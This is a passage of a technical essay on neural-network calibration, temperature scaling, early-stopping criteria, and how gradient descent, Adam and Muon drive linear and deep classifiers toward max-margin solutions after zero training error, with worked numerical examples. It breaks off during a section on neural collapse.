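Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied temperature scaling, a simple remedy for miscalibration. After training, the method divides all the scores by a single positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function. T is chosen to give the lowest loss on a validation set. Dividing by T keeps the scores in the same order, so no predicted label changes. For a linear classifier, temperature scaling is the same as dividing the scale of the weights by T.

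In the four-example test set with margins 0.1, 0.5, 3 and −1, the best temperature is about 1.59, and it lowers the mean loss from 0.620 to 0.602. After doubling the weights, the best temperature is 3.17 and the loss is again 0.602. The loss after temperature scaling therefore depends only on the direction of the weights, so it helps separate the effect of direction from the effect of scale.

Guo and colleagues wanted probabilities that people could trust. They sorted a network's predictions into 15 groups by confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen label, and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct labels. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, had an average gap of 16.5 percentage points and was mostly overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 1.3 points. For a five-layer network of a much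 older design, it reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 2.0. Temperature scaling did not help on a set of Reuters news articles, where the gap was already below one point.

They also tried giving each class its own multiplier. The fitted multipliers were nearly equal, and the results were about the same as with a single temperature. That one number corrected most of the overconfidence, as one would expect if excessive scale were the main cause.

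In another CIFAR-100 experiment, Guo and colleagues cut the step size tenfold at epoch 250, and the test loss and test error both dropped sharply. The test loss then rose, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. This improvement is much larger than the one Soudry and colleagues saw after zero training error, although a second tenfold cut in the step size at epoch 375 may have contributed to it. Guo and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which the network's accuracy improves but its probabilities get worse. The harm to the probabilities is small, though, if one number can repair them afterwards.

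Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the expected loss into two parts. The refinement part is the lowest loss one could reach by replacing the classifier's predicted probabilities with the actual class frequencies among the inputs that receive them. It measures how well the outputs distinguish the classes. The calibration part is the rest of the loss, which a correction after training can remove.

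They work this out for a linear classifier and two equally common classes whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread and opposite means. In the simplest version, the features are independent of each other and have a variance of 1. Let a be the length of the ideal weight vector times the cosine of the angle between it and the learned one. The error is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −a/2. It depends only on the direction, and so does the refinement part. The calibration part is zero when the scale equals a. If the ideal vector has length 2.5, their formulas give the following values:

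| Angle to ideal weights | a | Scale | Error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37° | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15.9% | 0.356 |
| 37° | 2.0 | 4.0 | 15.9% | 0.432 |
| 28° | 2.2 | 4.0 | 13.6% | 0.365 |
| 28° | 2.2 | 2.2 | 13.6% | 0.312 |

Between the first row and the third, training improves the direction and doubles the scale, which lowers the error but raises the loss. Temperature scaling then produces the classifier in the last row, whose loss is lower than the first row's.

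Real networks may not meet these assumptions, but they often behave similarly. Ranjan and colleagues found that dividing the logits by the best temperature made the test loss and test error curves follow similar trends again in their image experiments. The best temperature also rose during training on a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong labels.

Loss can reach its minimum before or after error does. Berta and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on large weights in their linear model. As they weakened it, the calibration part of the loss usually reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, which resembles what they saw with images. The refinement part reached its minimum first when a few informative features were hidden among many poor ones. In that case, the error can already be rising while the loss is still falling.

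### Choosing when to stop

Practitioners often use a validation set to decide when to stop training or which epoch's weights to keep. If they choose the epoch with the lowest validation loss, they may keep weights from before the validation error has stopped falling. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise watching the validation error instead.

*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) instead recommends choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss, based on a short run. Between epochs 6 and 9, the training loss fell by more than 60%, but the validation error rose from 25.2% to 26.4%. The rising validation loss was a useful warning in that run, but a single run in which the error changes by about one percentage point does not establish a general rule.

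Berta and colleagues propose a third criterion, the validation loss after temperature scaling, which does not depend on the scale. They trained two kinds of convolutional network ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each run lasted 300 epochs, and they used each criterion to choose an epoch from it. The table shows the resulting test error.

| Data and network | Lowest validation loss | Lowest validation error | Lowest rescaled loss |
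|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 26.8% | 26.9% | 27.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 21.6% | 21.4% | 21.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing the epoch by raw loss raised the error by about half a percentage point, well above the uncertainty of about 0.2 points. On the other two datasets, the choice hardly affected the error, but on CIFAR-100 the rescaled loss led to better probabilities. With temperature scaling applied to the final network in every case, the ResNet-18 had a test loss of 0.983 when the epoch was chosen by rescaled loss, compared with 1.015 by raw loss.

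The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, did as well as the validation error on CIFAR-10. This makes sense because no single example can have a Brier score above 2, so a few very confident mistakes can't dominate the average as they can with cross-entropy.

Berta and colleagues also tested the criteria on tabular data, using boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. On datasets with at least 10,000 examples, selecting by raw loss gave the earliest epoch on average, selecting by rescaled loss gave a later one, and selecting by error gave a late one. Selecting by error often gave a poor loss even after temperature scaling. The results were much noisier on small datasets.

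Ranjan and colleagues also choose the epoch after correcting the network, but their correction includes averaging the weights from all epochs so far. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can move the decision boundary. On satellite photographs of 62 kinds of land use, choosing the epoch from the corrected network instead of the raw one lowered the test error from 42.7% to 39.9%. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, it made almost no difference (9.10% against 9.09%).

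Choosing an epoch after a full run also differs from using the same criterion to end the run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Don't stop me now*, using 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. When they used the criterion to end the run, training stopped after 20 epochs without an improvement in it on the validation set. No criterion was best everywhere. After a full run, choosing the epoch by the measure they cared about, such as accuracy, often worked as well as choosing it by a loss, or better. When the criterion also ended training, accuracy and similar measures could do worse.

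A likely reason is that the error changes in steps. With 5,000 validation images, one more correct label lowers it by 0.02 percentage points. The error may not improve for 20 epochs even while the scores of misclassified images move towards the boundary, and stopping then would miss any gain that comes when they cross it.

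## How gradient descent on a linear classifier enlarges the margin

After a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, further training can change its predictions on new data only by changing the direction of its weights. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the max-margin separator, even though the loss has no term that rewards a large normalised margin. For linear classifiers, this supports the premise that continued training raises the normalised margin. But the direction changes very slowly, and how it changes depends on the loss, data, step size and training algorithm.

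### The theorem

The training data must be separable. The loss must be smooth, positive and always decreasing towards zero as the margin grows, with a slope that has an exponential tail, meaning it is almost proportional to exp(−margin) at large margins. The logistic loss qualifies because it nearly matches the exponential loss at large margins. The step size must be fixed and less than 2 divided by the largest curvature of the training loss, so that every step lowers the loss. The exponential loss has no largest curvature, so its step size limit depends on the initial loss.

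Under these conditions, the weights after t steps are

weights = ŵ × log t + remainder

where ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its normalised minimum margin is 1 divided by its length, so the shortest such vector is also the one with the largest normalised margin. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset, and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. As log t grows, the remainder matters less and less, and the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ. The starting weights and the step size affect only the remainder.

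With cross-entropy over several classes, gradient descent leads to the solution of a multi-class support vector machine, in which the correct class's score must exceed every other class's by at least 1. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, momentum (adding a fraction of the previous step to each new one) and random batches led to the same direction. If the score's constant term is added as an extra feature that always equals 1, the result differs slightly from an ordinary support vector machine, which leaves the constant's weight out of the length of the weight vector.

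### Why the direction settles there

On separable data the gradient of the loss is never zero, which is slightly stronger than the earlier result that no finite weights minimise the loss. The dot product of the gradient with any weight vector that separates the data is a sum with one term per example. Each term is the slope of the loss on that example, which is negative, times the margin the separating vector gives it, which is positive, so the sum is negative. Yet gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient towards zero. This is possible only if every example's margin under the trained weights grows without limit, so the weights must grow without limit too.

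Suppose the direction of the weight vector has settled and gives one example a normalised margin of 1 and another a normalised margin of 1.5. With the exponential loss, each example's term in the gradient has a factor of exp(−margin), where the margin is the normalised margin times the scale of the weights. At scale 2, this factor is e times as large for the closer example as for the other, and at scale 20 it is about 22,000 times as large. As the scale grows, almost the whole gradient eventually comes from the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors.

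From then on, each step adds positive multiples of the support vectors to the weights, and the earlier weights become negligible by comparison. If we rescale the limiting direction so that its smallest margin is 1, it has the form

ŵ = sum over the examples of α × label × features

where α is never negative, and is zero for every example with a margin above 1. These are the optimality conditions of the support vector machine, and a short calculation shows why they are enough. Let w be any other weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The product ŵ·w is the sum of each α times that example's margin under w, so it is at least the sum of the α's. The product ŵ·ŵ equals the sum of the α's, because every example with a positive α has a margin of exactly 1 under ŵ. Hence ŵ·w is at least ŵ·ŵ, and since a product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths,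 w is at least as long as ŵ.

The weights grow logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. When the weights equal g × ŵ, the support vectors have margin g, so each step increases g by an amount proportional to exp(−g). Setting g = log t fits, because exp(−log t) is 1/t, and log t grows by about 1/t per step.

This sketch assumes that the direction of the weights converges. The full proof substitutes the formula for the weights into the update rule and shows that the changes in the remainder have a finite sum.

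### One step of gradient descent

Two of the support vectors in Soudry and colleagues' illustration are the positive examples (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). Start from the weights (1, 0) and take one step of size 1 on the sum of the two exponential losses. The margins are 0.5 and 1.5, so the pulls are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−1.5) = 0.223. The step adds

0.607 × (0.5, 1.5) + 0.223 × (1.5, 0.5) = (0.638, 1.021)

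| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (1.638, 1.021) |
| Margin of (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 2.35 |
| Margin of (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.97 |
| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Total loss | 0.830 | 0.147 |
| Weight length | 1 | 1.93 |
| Normalised minimum margin | 0.5 | 1.22 |

The largest possible normalised margin is √2, about 1.41, in the direction (1, 1). The step reduced the angle between the weights and that direction from 45 degrees to 13 degrees. A positive test example at (−0.5, 1) scored −0.5 before the step and scores 0.2 after it, so the classifier now labels it correctly. The same step would have made the classifier mislabel a negative test example at that point.

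The loss has already fallen by more than four fifths, so the gradient is smaller and the next step raises the normalised margin only from 1.22 to 1.25. After a thousand steps, the normalised margin is about 1.40.

### Slow convergence

The training loss falls like 1/t, while the gap between the normalised minimum margin and its largest possible value shrinks like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues constructed a dataset on which neither rate can be improved, apart from a possible log log factor.

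| Steps | 1/t | 1/log t |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.072 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 0.036 |

Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the bound on the loss by a thousand but only halves the bound on the gap. Halving it again takes a trillion steps.

The two examples above are unusually favourable because they lie symmetrically around the max-margin direction. A less balanced pair shows the typical rate. Take positive examples at (1, 3) and (1, −1), for which the max-margin direction is (1, 0) and the normalised margin is 1. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Wu, Braverman and Lee, 2023) splits the weights into a part along the max-margin direction and a part perpendicular to it. The first part grows like log t. The second converges to the value that minimises the exponential loss of the support vectors,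 computed from only their perpendicular components. Here that loss is exp(−3v) + exp(v), which is smallest at v = (ln 3)/4, about 0.27.

So the second weight stays near 0.27 while the first keeps growing. When the first weight is 7, the normalised minimum margin is 0.960. When the first weight reaches 14, which takes about 1,100 times as many steps, the margin is 0.980. Meanwhile, the weight vector turns by 1.1 degrees. By the angle rule from the previous section, this turn changes the classifier's label on about 0.6% of inputs if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions.

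The normalised margin doesn't have to rise at every step either. If training on this pair starts from (1, 0), the weights already point in the max-margin direction. Both examples have the same weight in the gradient at first, but (1, 3) has the larger second feature, so one step of size 0.1 on the exponential loss moves the weights to about (1.07, 0.07). The normalised minimum margin drops from 1 to 0.93, and the weights approach the max-margin direction again only in the limit.

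Much of the turning toward the max-margin direction happens early. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, simulated gradient descent on two datasets, and in both the alignment levelled off while the weights were still growing. Bao proved that in this early phase the cosine of the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction rises like log log t, and gave a matching lower bound on the time required. The guarantee holds only up to a threshold that depends on the data. For inputs of length at most 1 and a maximum margin of 0.1, the guaranteed cosine is about 0.32 at best, an angle of 72 degrees. The simulations showed much closer alignment, and Bao leaves closing this gap as an open problem.

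Training can go faster if the step size grows as the gradient shrinks. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) divided each step by the size of the gradient and proved that, for the exponential loss, the gap to the maximum margin then shrinks at least as fast as log t/√t. That bound falls about sixteenfold between a thousand and a million steps, compared with twofold for fixed steps. Later analyses, summarised by Fan and Szepesvári (2026) in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, improved the rate for normalised steps to 1/t and reached log t/t² with accelerated methods. Plain gradient descent is therefore slow because it takes fixed steps on a vanishing gradient, not because the max-margin direction is hard to reach.

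### Losses with other tails

The exponential tail matters because it makes the closest examples dominate the gradient as the weights grow. Suppose instead that the steepness of a loss falls like 1/margin³. The loss on an example with 1.5 times the margin of another is then 0.30 times as steep, however large the weights become. Distant examples therefore keep their influence and can permanently prevent the weights from converging to the max-margin direction. Nacson and colleagues proved that gradient descent need not converge to that direction if the loss has a polynomial tail like this one. It does converge, under some technical conditions, for losses that eventually fall faster than every power of the margin. Within a broad family of such losses, the exponential tail gives the best rate at a fixed step size, so changing the tail does not improve on the 1/log t rate.

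The hinge loss is zero for margins above 1, so gradient descent on it stops once every margin exceeds 1. On the examples (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), the weights (3, 0) give margins of 1.5 and 4.5, so the normalised minimum margin stays at 0.5 however long training lasts. A support vector machine finds the max-margin separator only because its objective also penalises long weight vectors.

The squared loss has a finite minimum, where gradient descent stops. If there are more features than examples, many weight vectors have zero loss, and gradient descent from zero weights converges to the shortest of them. That vector gives every example a margin of exactly 1, which can separate the data poorly. Suppose there are positive examples at (1, 0) and (3, 1). The max-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives margins of 1 and 3. The squared loss is zero only at the weights (1, −2), which reduce the margin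 of 3 to 1 but have a normalised minimum margin of only 0.45. With the squared loss, the starting point also affects which solution gradient descent reaches when there are several, whereas an exponential tail removes its influence.

### Data that cannot be separated

If no linear classifier labels every training example correctly, the weights need not grow in every direction. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) shows how to divide any dataset into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some weight vector gives it a positive margin without giving any other example a negative one. In the remaining part, any weight vector that gets one example right gets another wrong.

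For example, suppose a positive example lies at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0), while four further examples all lie at (0, 1), three of them positive and one negative. The first two form the separable part, and fitting them makes the first weight grow without limit. The other four conflict, and the loss on them is lowest when the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 75%, which happens when the second weight is ln 3, about 1.10. The weights therefore move out along the line (r, 1.10) as r increases, and their direction approaches (1, 0), the max-margin direction of the separable part. The negative example at (0, 1) stays misclassified however long training lasts, so the training error remains one in six.

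Ji and Telgarsky proved that gradient descent follows a line of this kind on every dataset. The direction converges at a logarithmic rate, as before, while the weights that handle the conflicting examples approach their finite values much faster. When the separable part is empty, all the weights converge to a finite optimum, after which further training changes neither the loss nor the predicted labels. The max-margin theorem therefore applies only if the classifier is flexible enough to reach zero training error. Linear classifiers with more features than examples usually are, as are most large neural networks.

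### Large steps

Engineers often use larger steps than the theorem allows, and the training loss then oscillates as it falls. When Wu, Braverman and Lee trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from eights, using 1,000 images, the loss fell smoothly at a step size of 0.01 but oscillated at 0.1 and above. They proved that with the logistic loss, the classifier's direction still approaches the max-margin separator at any fixed step size, provided that the data are separable and the support vectors meet a mild condition. Over a large number of steps t, the direction converges at a rate of 1/log t and the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t.

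This robustness depends on the loss. Suppose two positive examples lie at (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), the initial weights are (0, 1), and the step size is 4. The example at (0.2, −1) initially has a margin of −1.

| Loss | Weights after one step | Exponential or logistic loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | (2.47, −8.40) | 3.09, then about 2,700 |
| Logistic | (0.80, −0.85) | 1.63, then 1.41 |

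The exponential loss is steep wherever a margin is negative, so each overshoot leads to a larger one. Wu, Braverman and Lee proved that in this situation the second weight changes sign at every step and the loss goes to infinity. The steepness of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, which limits the length of every step. The two losses have the same tail, and gradient descent with small steps converges to the same direction on both.

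Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, worked out how long the oscillation can last. For a fixed number of examples n and features d, the worst case grows like (log η)^(min(n, d) − 2), where η is the step size. With three examples and three features, raising the step size from a thousand to a million about doubles the longest possible oscillating phase. An earlier upper bound grew in proportion to the step size. In their simulation with three examples, the loss kept oscillating even after every example had a positive margin, because two examples alternately dominated the gradient. The training loss can therefore rise after training error reaches zero, and gradient descent can still eventually converge to the max-margin separator.

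Gradient descent has no such guarantee on non-separable data. Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, constructed datasets on which it ends in a repeating cycle instead of at the minimum. This can happen even when the step size is small enough to guarantee convergence from a starting point near the minimum.

### Optimisers that favour a different margin

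The normalised margin so far has been the margin divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This measure of length is natural for gradient descent, but other measures are natural for other algorithms. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so all the weights move at roughly the same speed.

With a single positive example at (2, 1), gradient descent starting from zero weights adds multiples of (2, 1), so the weights keep that direction. An idealised Adam adds equal amounts to both weights, which gives the direction (1, 1).

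| Direction | Margin divided by length | Margin divided by largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), gradient descent | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1), idealised Adam | 2.12 | 3 |

Each algorithm finds the best direction by its own measure, and the two classifiers disagree on some inputs. For example, a new input at (1, −1.5) has a positive score with the direction (2, 1) and a negative score with (1, 1).

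Soudry and colleagues had already observed that Adam did not reach the Euclidean max-margin separator after two million epochs on a small dataset. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved that on separable data Adam converges to the largest max-norm margin, which is the margin divided by the largest absolute weight. For some schedules of decreasing step sizes, it converges in polynomial time, much faster than gradient descent's logarithmic rate.

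That proof leaves out a small positive constant ε, which Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With ε included, the limit again maximizes the Euclidean margin, because the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than ε. From then on, Adam divides every weight's update by nearly the same number, which is ordinary gradient descent with a large step.

Fan and Szepesvári described what happens between these two regimes when the step size falls like 1/√t. Adam's updates become nearly proportional to the gradient after a number of steps that grows like the square of log(1/ε), but the classifier still has almost the largest max-norm margin at that point. Coming within a fixed distance of the best Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, because the weights are already long and must move a lot to turn noticeably, and by then they move logarithmically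 slowly.

This was tested on eight synthetic datasets with 64 examples and 128 features. With ε at 10⁻¹¹, the smallest value tried, 83% of the gap between the two kinds of margin remained when the updates had become nearly proportional to the gradient. A change of direction this late in training can lower or raise test error while training error stays at zero.

Batch size can also change which margin Adam maximizes. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) presents datasets on which Adam without ε, using one example per step, converges to the Euclidean max-margin separator instead of the max-norm one. Signum, a simpler method that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, maximizes the max-norm margin at any batch size.

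Muon, a newer optimiser for training large language models, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Its idealised form replaces the gradient matrix with one whose non-zero singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions, all equal 1. With the features 2 and 1 on the diagonal of a matrix, gradient descent again keeps the ratio 2 to 1, while idealised Muon makes the two entries equal. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves that idealised Muon maximises the spectral margin, which is the margin relative to the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

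Software for Muon approximates this replacement by dividing the gradient by its length plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then applying a polynomial a fixed number of times, usually five. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that this version converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction. As with Adam, the constant dominates when the gradient is tiny, which makes the update proportional to the gradient. Removing the constant does not necessarily restore the spectral margin. In the diagonal example, one application of a simpler cubic polynomial gives a ratio of about 1.57 to 1, which maximises neither margin. With that polynomial, increasing the number of applications logarithmically during training does restore the spectral margin.

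### Limit theorems and runs of ordinary length

The limiting behaviour proved for Adam and Muon can be far from what happens in actual training. With Muon's default settings, five applications of the polynomial multiply a very small input by about 485, so the update is proportional to the gradient only once the gradient is well below 10⁻⁷/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For inputs of length at most 1 and a maximum margin of 0.1, that requires an average loss below roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹. The proof for the logistic loss without momentum also assumes a step size of at most about 10⁻⁹, which may not be necessary but is far smaller than the step sizes people use with Muon. Idealised Muon may be a better guide to a run of normal length, even though the theorem about the practical version describes the software more faithfully.

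Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, found an even more extreme case. Their model computes a linear score, but each weight is the difference of two trained numbers, each raised to the power D, as in a simple network with D layers. All the trained numbers start at the same value α. With D = 2, as training time goes to infinity, the model maximises the margin relative to the sum of the absolute weights, which favours solutions that use few features. If α is large, however, training first approaches the Euclidean max-margin separator and leaves it only when the loss falls to around exp(−α²), ignoring constants, which is about 10⁻⁹⁸ for α = 15. In their simulations, the trained classifiers matched neither max-margin solution, even in tiny problems with moderate values of α and realistic losses.

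Plain gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the same direction from any starting point, and the weights often come fairly close to it early on. The theorem explains why the direction keeps turning after training error reaches zero, but not how much the remaining turn lowers test error. A classifier that is 2 degrees from its limit can improve only on test examples within a narrow wedge, while one that has just reached zero training error may still have a long way to turn. Continuing from 2,000 to 4,000 steps lowers 1/log t by only 8%. This fits the tiny change in validation error late in the CIFAR-10 run, although the theorem does not cover that network because it was not linear.

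## What happens in deep networks after zero training error

Training a deep network past zero error can alter its predictions in more ways than training a linear classifier, because the network's features change along with the decision boundary. The outcome is also harder to predict. Lyu and Li proved in 2019 that a smoothed version of the normalised margin still cannot fall once the loss is low enough. In experiments, margins do grow after training error reaches zero, but test error can fall, stay flat or rise.

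### A margin that cannot fall

The theorem concerns homogeneous networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the total loss drops below a threshold that guarantees zero training error (1 for the exponential loss, ln 2 for the logistic loss and cross-entropy), the smoothed normalised margin never decreases, and it increases whenever the direction of the weights changes. The loss goes to zero and the weight norm grows to infinity, which closes the gap between the smoothed margin and the true normalised minimum margin. The true margin can still fall temporarily.

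The core of the proof is short. Let ρ be the length of the weight vector and S the total exponential loss. The smoothed margin is then log(1/S) divided by ρ to the power L. At any moment, the weights move outward at some speed v, which lengthens the vector, and sideways at some speed u, which turns it. Under gradient flow, S falls at the rate v² + u². Lengthening the weights by 1% raises every margin by about L%, and this links v to the margins:

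ρ × v = L × (sum over examples of exp(−margin) × margin)

No single example's loss exceeds the total, so every margin is at least log(1/S), and ρv is at least L × S × log(1/S). The logarithm of the smoothed margin changes at the rate

(v² + u²) / (S log(1/S)) − L × v/ρ

Putting the larger quantity ρv/L in place of S log(1/S) can only shrink this, which leaves

rate of change ≥ L × u² / (ρ × v)

The right-hand side is never negative. Outward movement alone at least holds the smoothed margin steady, and any turn raises it.

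The margins grow as slowly as in the linear case. Lyu and Li showed that after t steps the length of the weights in a network with L layers is proportional to (log t)^(1/L). Between a thousand and a million steps, the weights of a four-layer network therefore lengthen by only about 19%. The margins grow like the L-th power of that length, so they double over the same steps.

### Why the limit need not be the largest margin

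Finding the largest normalised margin is the same as finding the weights with the smallest norm that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights settle towards satisfies the first-order conditions of this problem, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These conditions require the weights to be a sum of non-negative multiples of the margin gradients of the examples whose margin is exactly 1.

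For a linear classifier, the gradient of a margin is the label times the features, so the conditions reduce to those that the previous section showed to be sufficient. In a network, the gradients depend on the weights, and many different weight vectors can satisfy the conditions, including some that do not have the largest possible margin.

A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the problem. Its score is a³ × (feature 1) + b³ × (feature 2), which is homogeneous in the weights with degree L = 3, and its only training example is a positive one at (1, 2). Gradient flow on the exponential loss changes a at a rate proportional to a² and b at a rate proportional to 2b², with the same factor for both. The path has an exact solution, in which 1/b − 2/a stays constant throughout training.

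| Starting weights (a, b) | What happens | Normalised margin at the start | Normalised margin in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25) | a grows without limit, b stays below 0.5 | 0.94 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | b grows without limit, a stays below 2 | 1.06 | 2 |

Both runs start with zero training error and a loss below the threshold, and the normalised margin rises in both. One ends with half the margin of the other, and the two classifiers give different labels to a new input at (1, −1). With these positive starting weights, training reaches the larger margin only if b starts at more than half of a. The final classifier therefore depends on the starting weights in this network, whereas it never does for a linear classifier with an exponential-tailed loss.

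Lyu and Li also showed that the limiting direction is the max-margin separator for a support vector machine whose features are the gradients of the network's score at that limit. In the example, an input (x₁, x₂) has gradient features (3a²x₁, 3b²x₂), which become (3x₁, 0) at the direction (1, 0). The second feature is always zero there, so (1, 0) is the best direction for those features. The network has maximised the margin in a feature space that training produced, and a better feature space may exist.

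The direction of the weights does not always converge. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous model in which it keeps rotating forever. In 2020, Ji and Telgarsky proved that it does converge for gradient flow on the networks people use in practice.

### Random batches, residual connections and other departures

Lyu and Li extended their results from gradient flow to gradient descent with small steps, but only for networks whose score varies smoothly with the weights. This excludes ReLU networks, because a ReLU unit has a kink at zero. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, covered ReLU networks with two classes, a constant step size and random batches. They use a subgradient in place of the gradient at a kink, and treat the changing direction of the weights as a noisy version of a flow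 that increases the normalised margin. The noise fades during training, and the direction approaches the set of points that satisfy Lyu and Li's conditions.

The analysis of training with random batches requires the assumption that the normalised margin eventually stays above some positive number. With gradient flow, a low enough loss at one moment guarantees this for the rest of training. With random batches, a step that helps one batch can hurt the examples outside it, so training error can rise again after reaching zero.

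Many networks are not homogeneous. A bias term does not grow when the input features of its layer do, and a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, although the two grow at different rates. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for networks whose departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than the output does. When its weights are large, such a network behaves like a homogeneous one, called its homogenisation, and the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions for that homogeneous network.

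This requires a lower loss threshold than for homogeneous models. Cai and colleagues show why with a family of one-weight models, one of which has the score θ³ + 3θ² on a single positive example. At θ = −1, the score is 2, so the model classifies the example correctly. The slope of the score there is −3, so training decreases θ until it reaches −2, where the slope is zero and the score is 4. Training stops there with a loss of exp(−4), about 0.018, even though this is far below the threshold of 1 that would be enough for a homogeneous model. The normalised margin, which is the score divided by the cube of the weight's size, has fallen from 2 to 0.5. The cubic term dominates at large weights and is negative when θ is negative, so the model classifies the example correctly only because of the quadratic term.

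The result covers ResNets and DenseNets, two widely used image architectures, once their usual batch normalisation is removed. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using the average and spread of each batch. The result also covers common smooth replacements for ReLU and some forms of attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different words. It excludes all normalisation layers and the softmax attention that most language models use, because their outputs stay bounded however large the weights become.

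*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves margin results for Adam and Muon, which the previous section discussed in the linear case. The results again establish only the first-order conditions and require a smooth network.

### Ten thousand epochs on handwritten digits

Lyu and Li also trained four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. At a constant learning rate (step size) of 0.01, the networks fitted every training label after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin kept rising but was still only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

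To counteract the shrinking gradient, they set the learning rate to a base rate divided by the previous epoch's average loss. If the loss fell during an epoch, they raised the base rate by 15%. If it rose, they lowered the base rate by 7% and ran the epoch again. With this schedule, the normalised margin reached about 0.0012 after 10,000 epochs, nearly seven times as much. The training loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too small for a computer's ordinary number format, so they had to track its logarithm.

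The normalised margin also grew in a version of the network with bias terms, which the theorem did not cover, and in a larger network trained on CIFAR-10. Both experiments and a proof therefore support the premise that further training raises this margin.

They saved the network without bias terms at five points in the fast run. It had zero training error at all of them.

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test error |
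|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 0.7% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 0.7% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 0.7% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 0.9% |

On MNIST, the margin grew about twentyfold while the test error rose by 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 20 images out of 10,000. That rise is too small to count as evidence of harm, but if a larger margin lowered test error in any simple way, a twentyfold increase should have produced some improvement. Gains would have been hard to find on MNIST, though, because the error was already below 1%. On CIFAR-10, the test error also changed only slightly, and Lyu and Li left the gap between the margin theory and the test results for later work.

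Longer training did improve robustness, which Lyu and Li measured as the smallest change to an image's pixels that makes the network change its label. They searched for this change with a standard attack method. On both training and test images, the network from epoch 10,000 withstood clearly larger changes than the one from epoch 38. The theory predicts something like this, because an image's distance from the boundary is at least its normalised margin divided by the largest rate at which the score can change as the pixels change. For small changes to test images, however, the curves for all five networks nearly coincided. Most of the benefit went to images that were already some distance from the boundary, and moving those further away does not correct any labels.

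### Neural collapse

The normalised minimum margin compresses a network into one number, which a single awkward training image can determine. Papyan and colleagues looked at all the training images together, through their last-layer features, the numbers that the network passes to its final linear layer. During the terminal phase, they saw four changes, which they named neural collapse:

1. Images of the same class get nearly identical features, so that each class shrinks to a point, its class mean.
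2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles that are as wide as possible.
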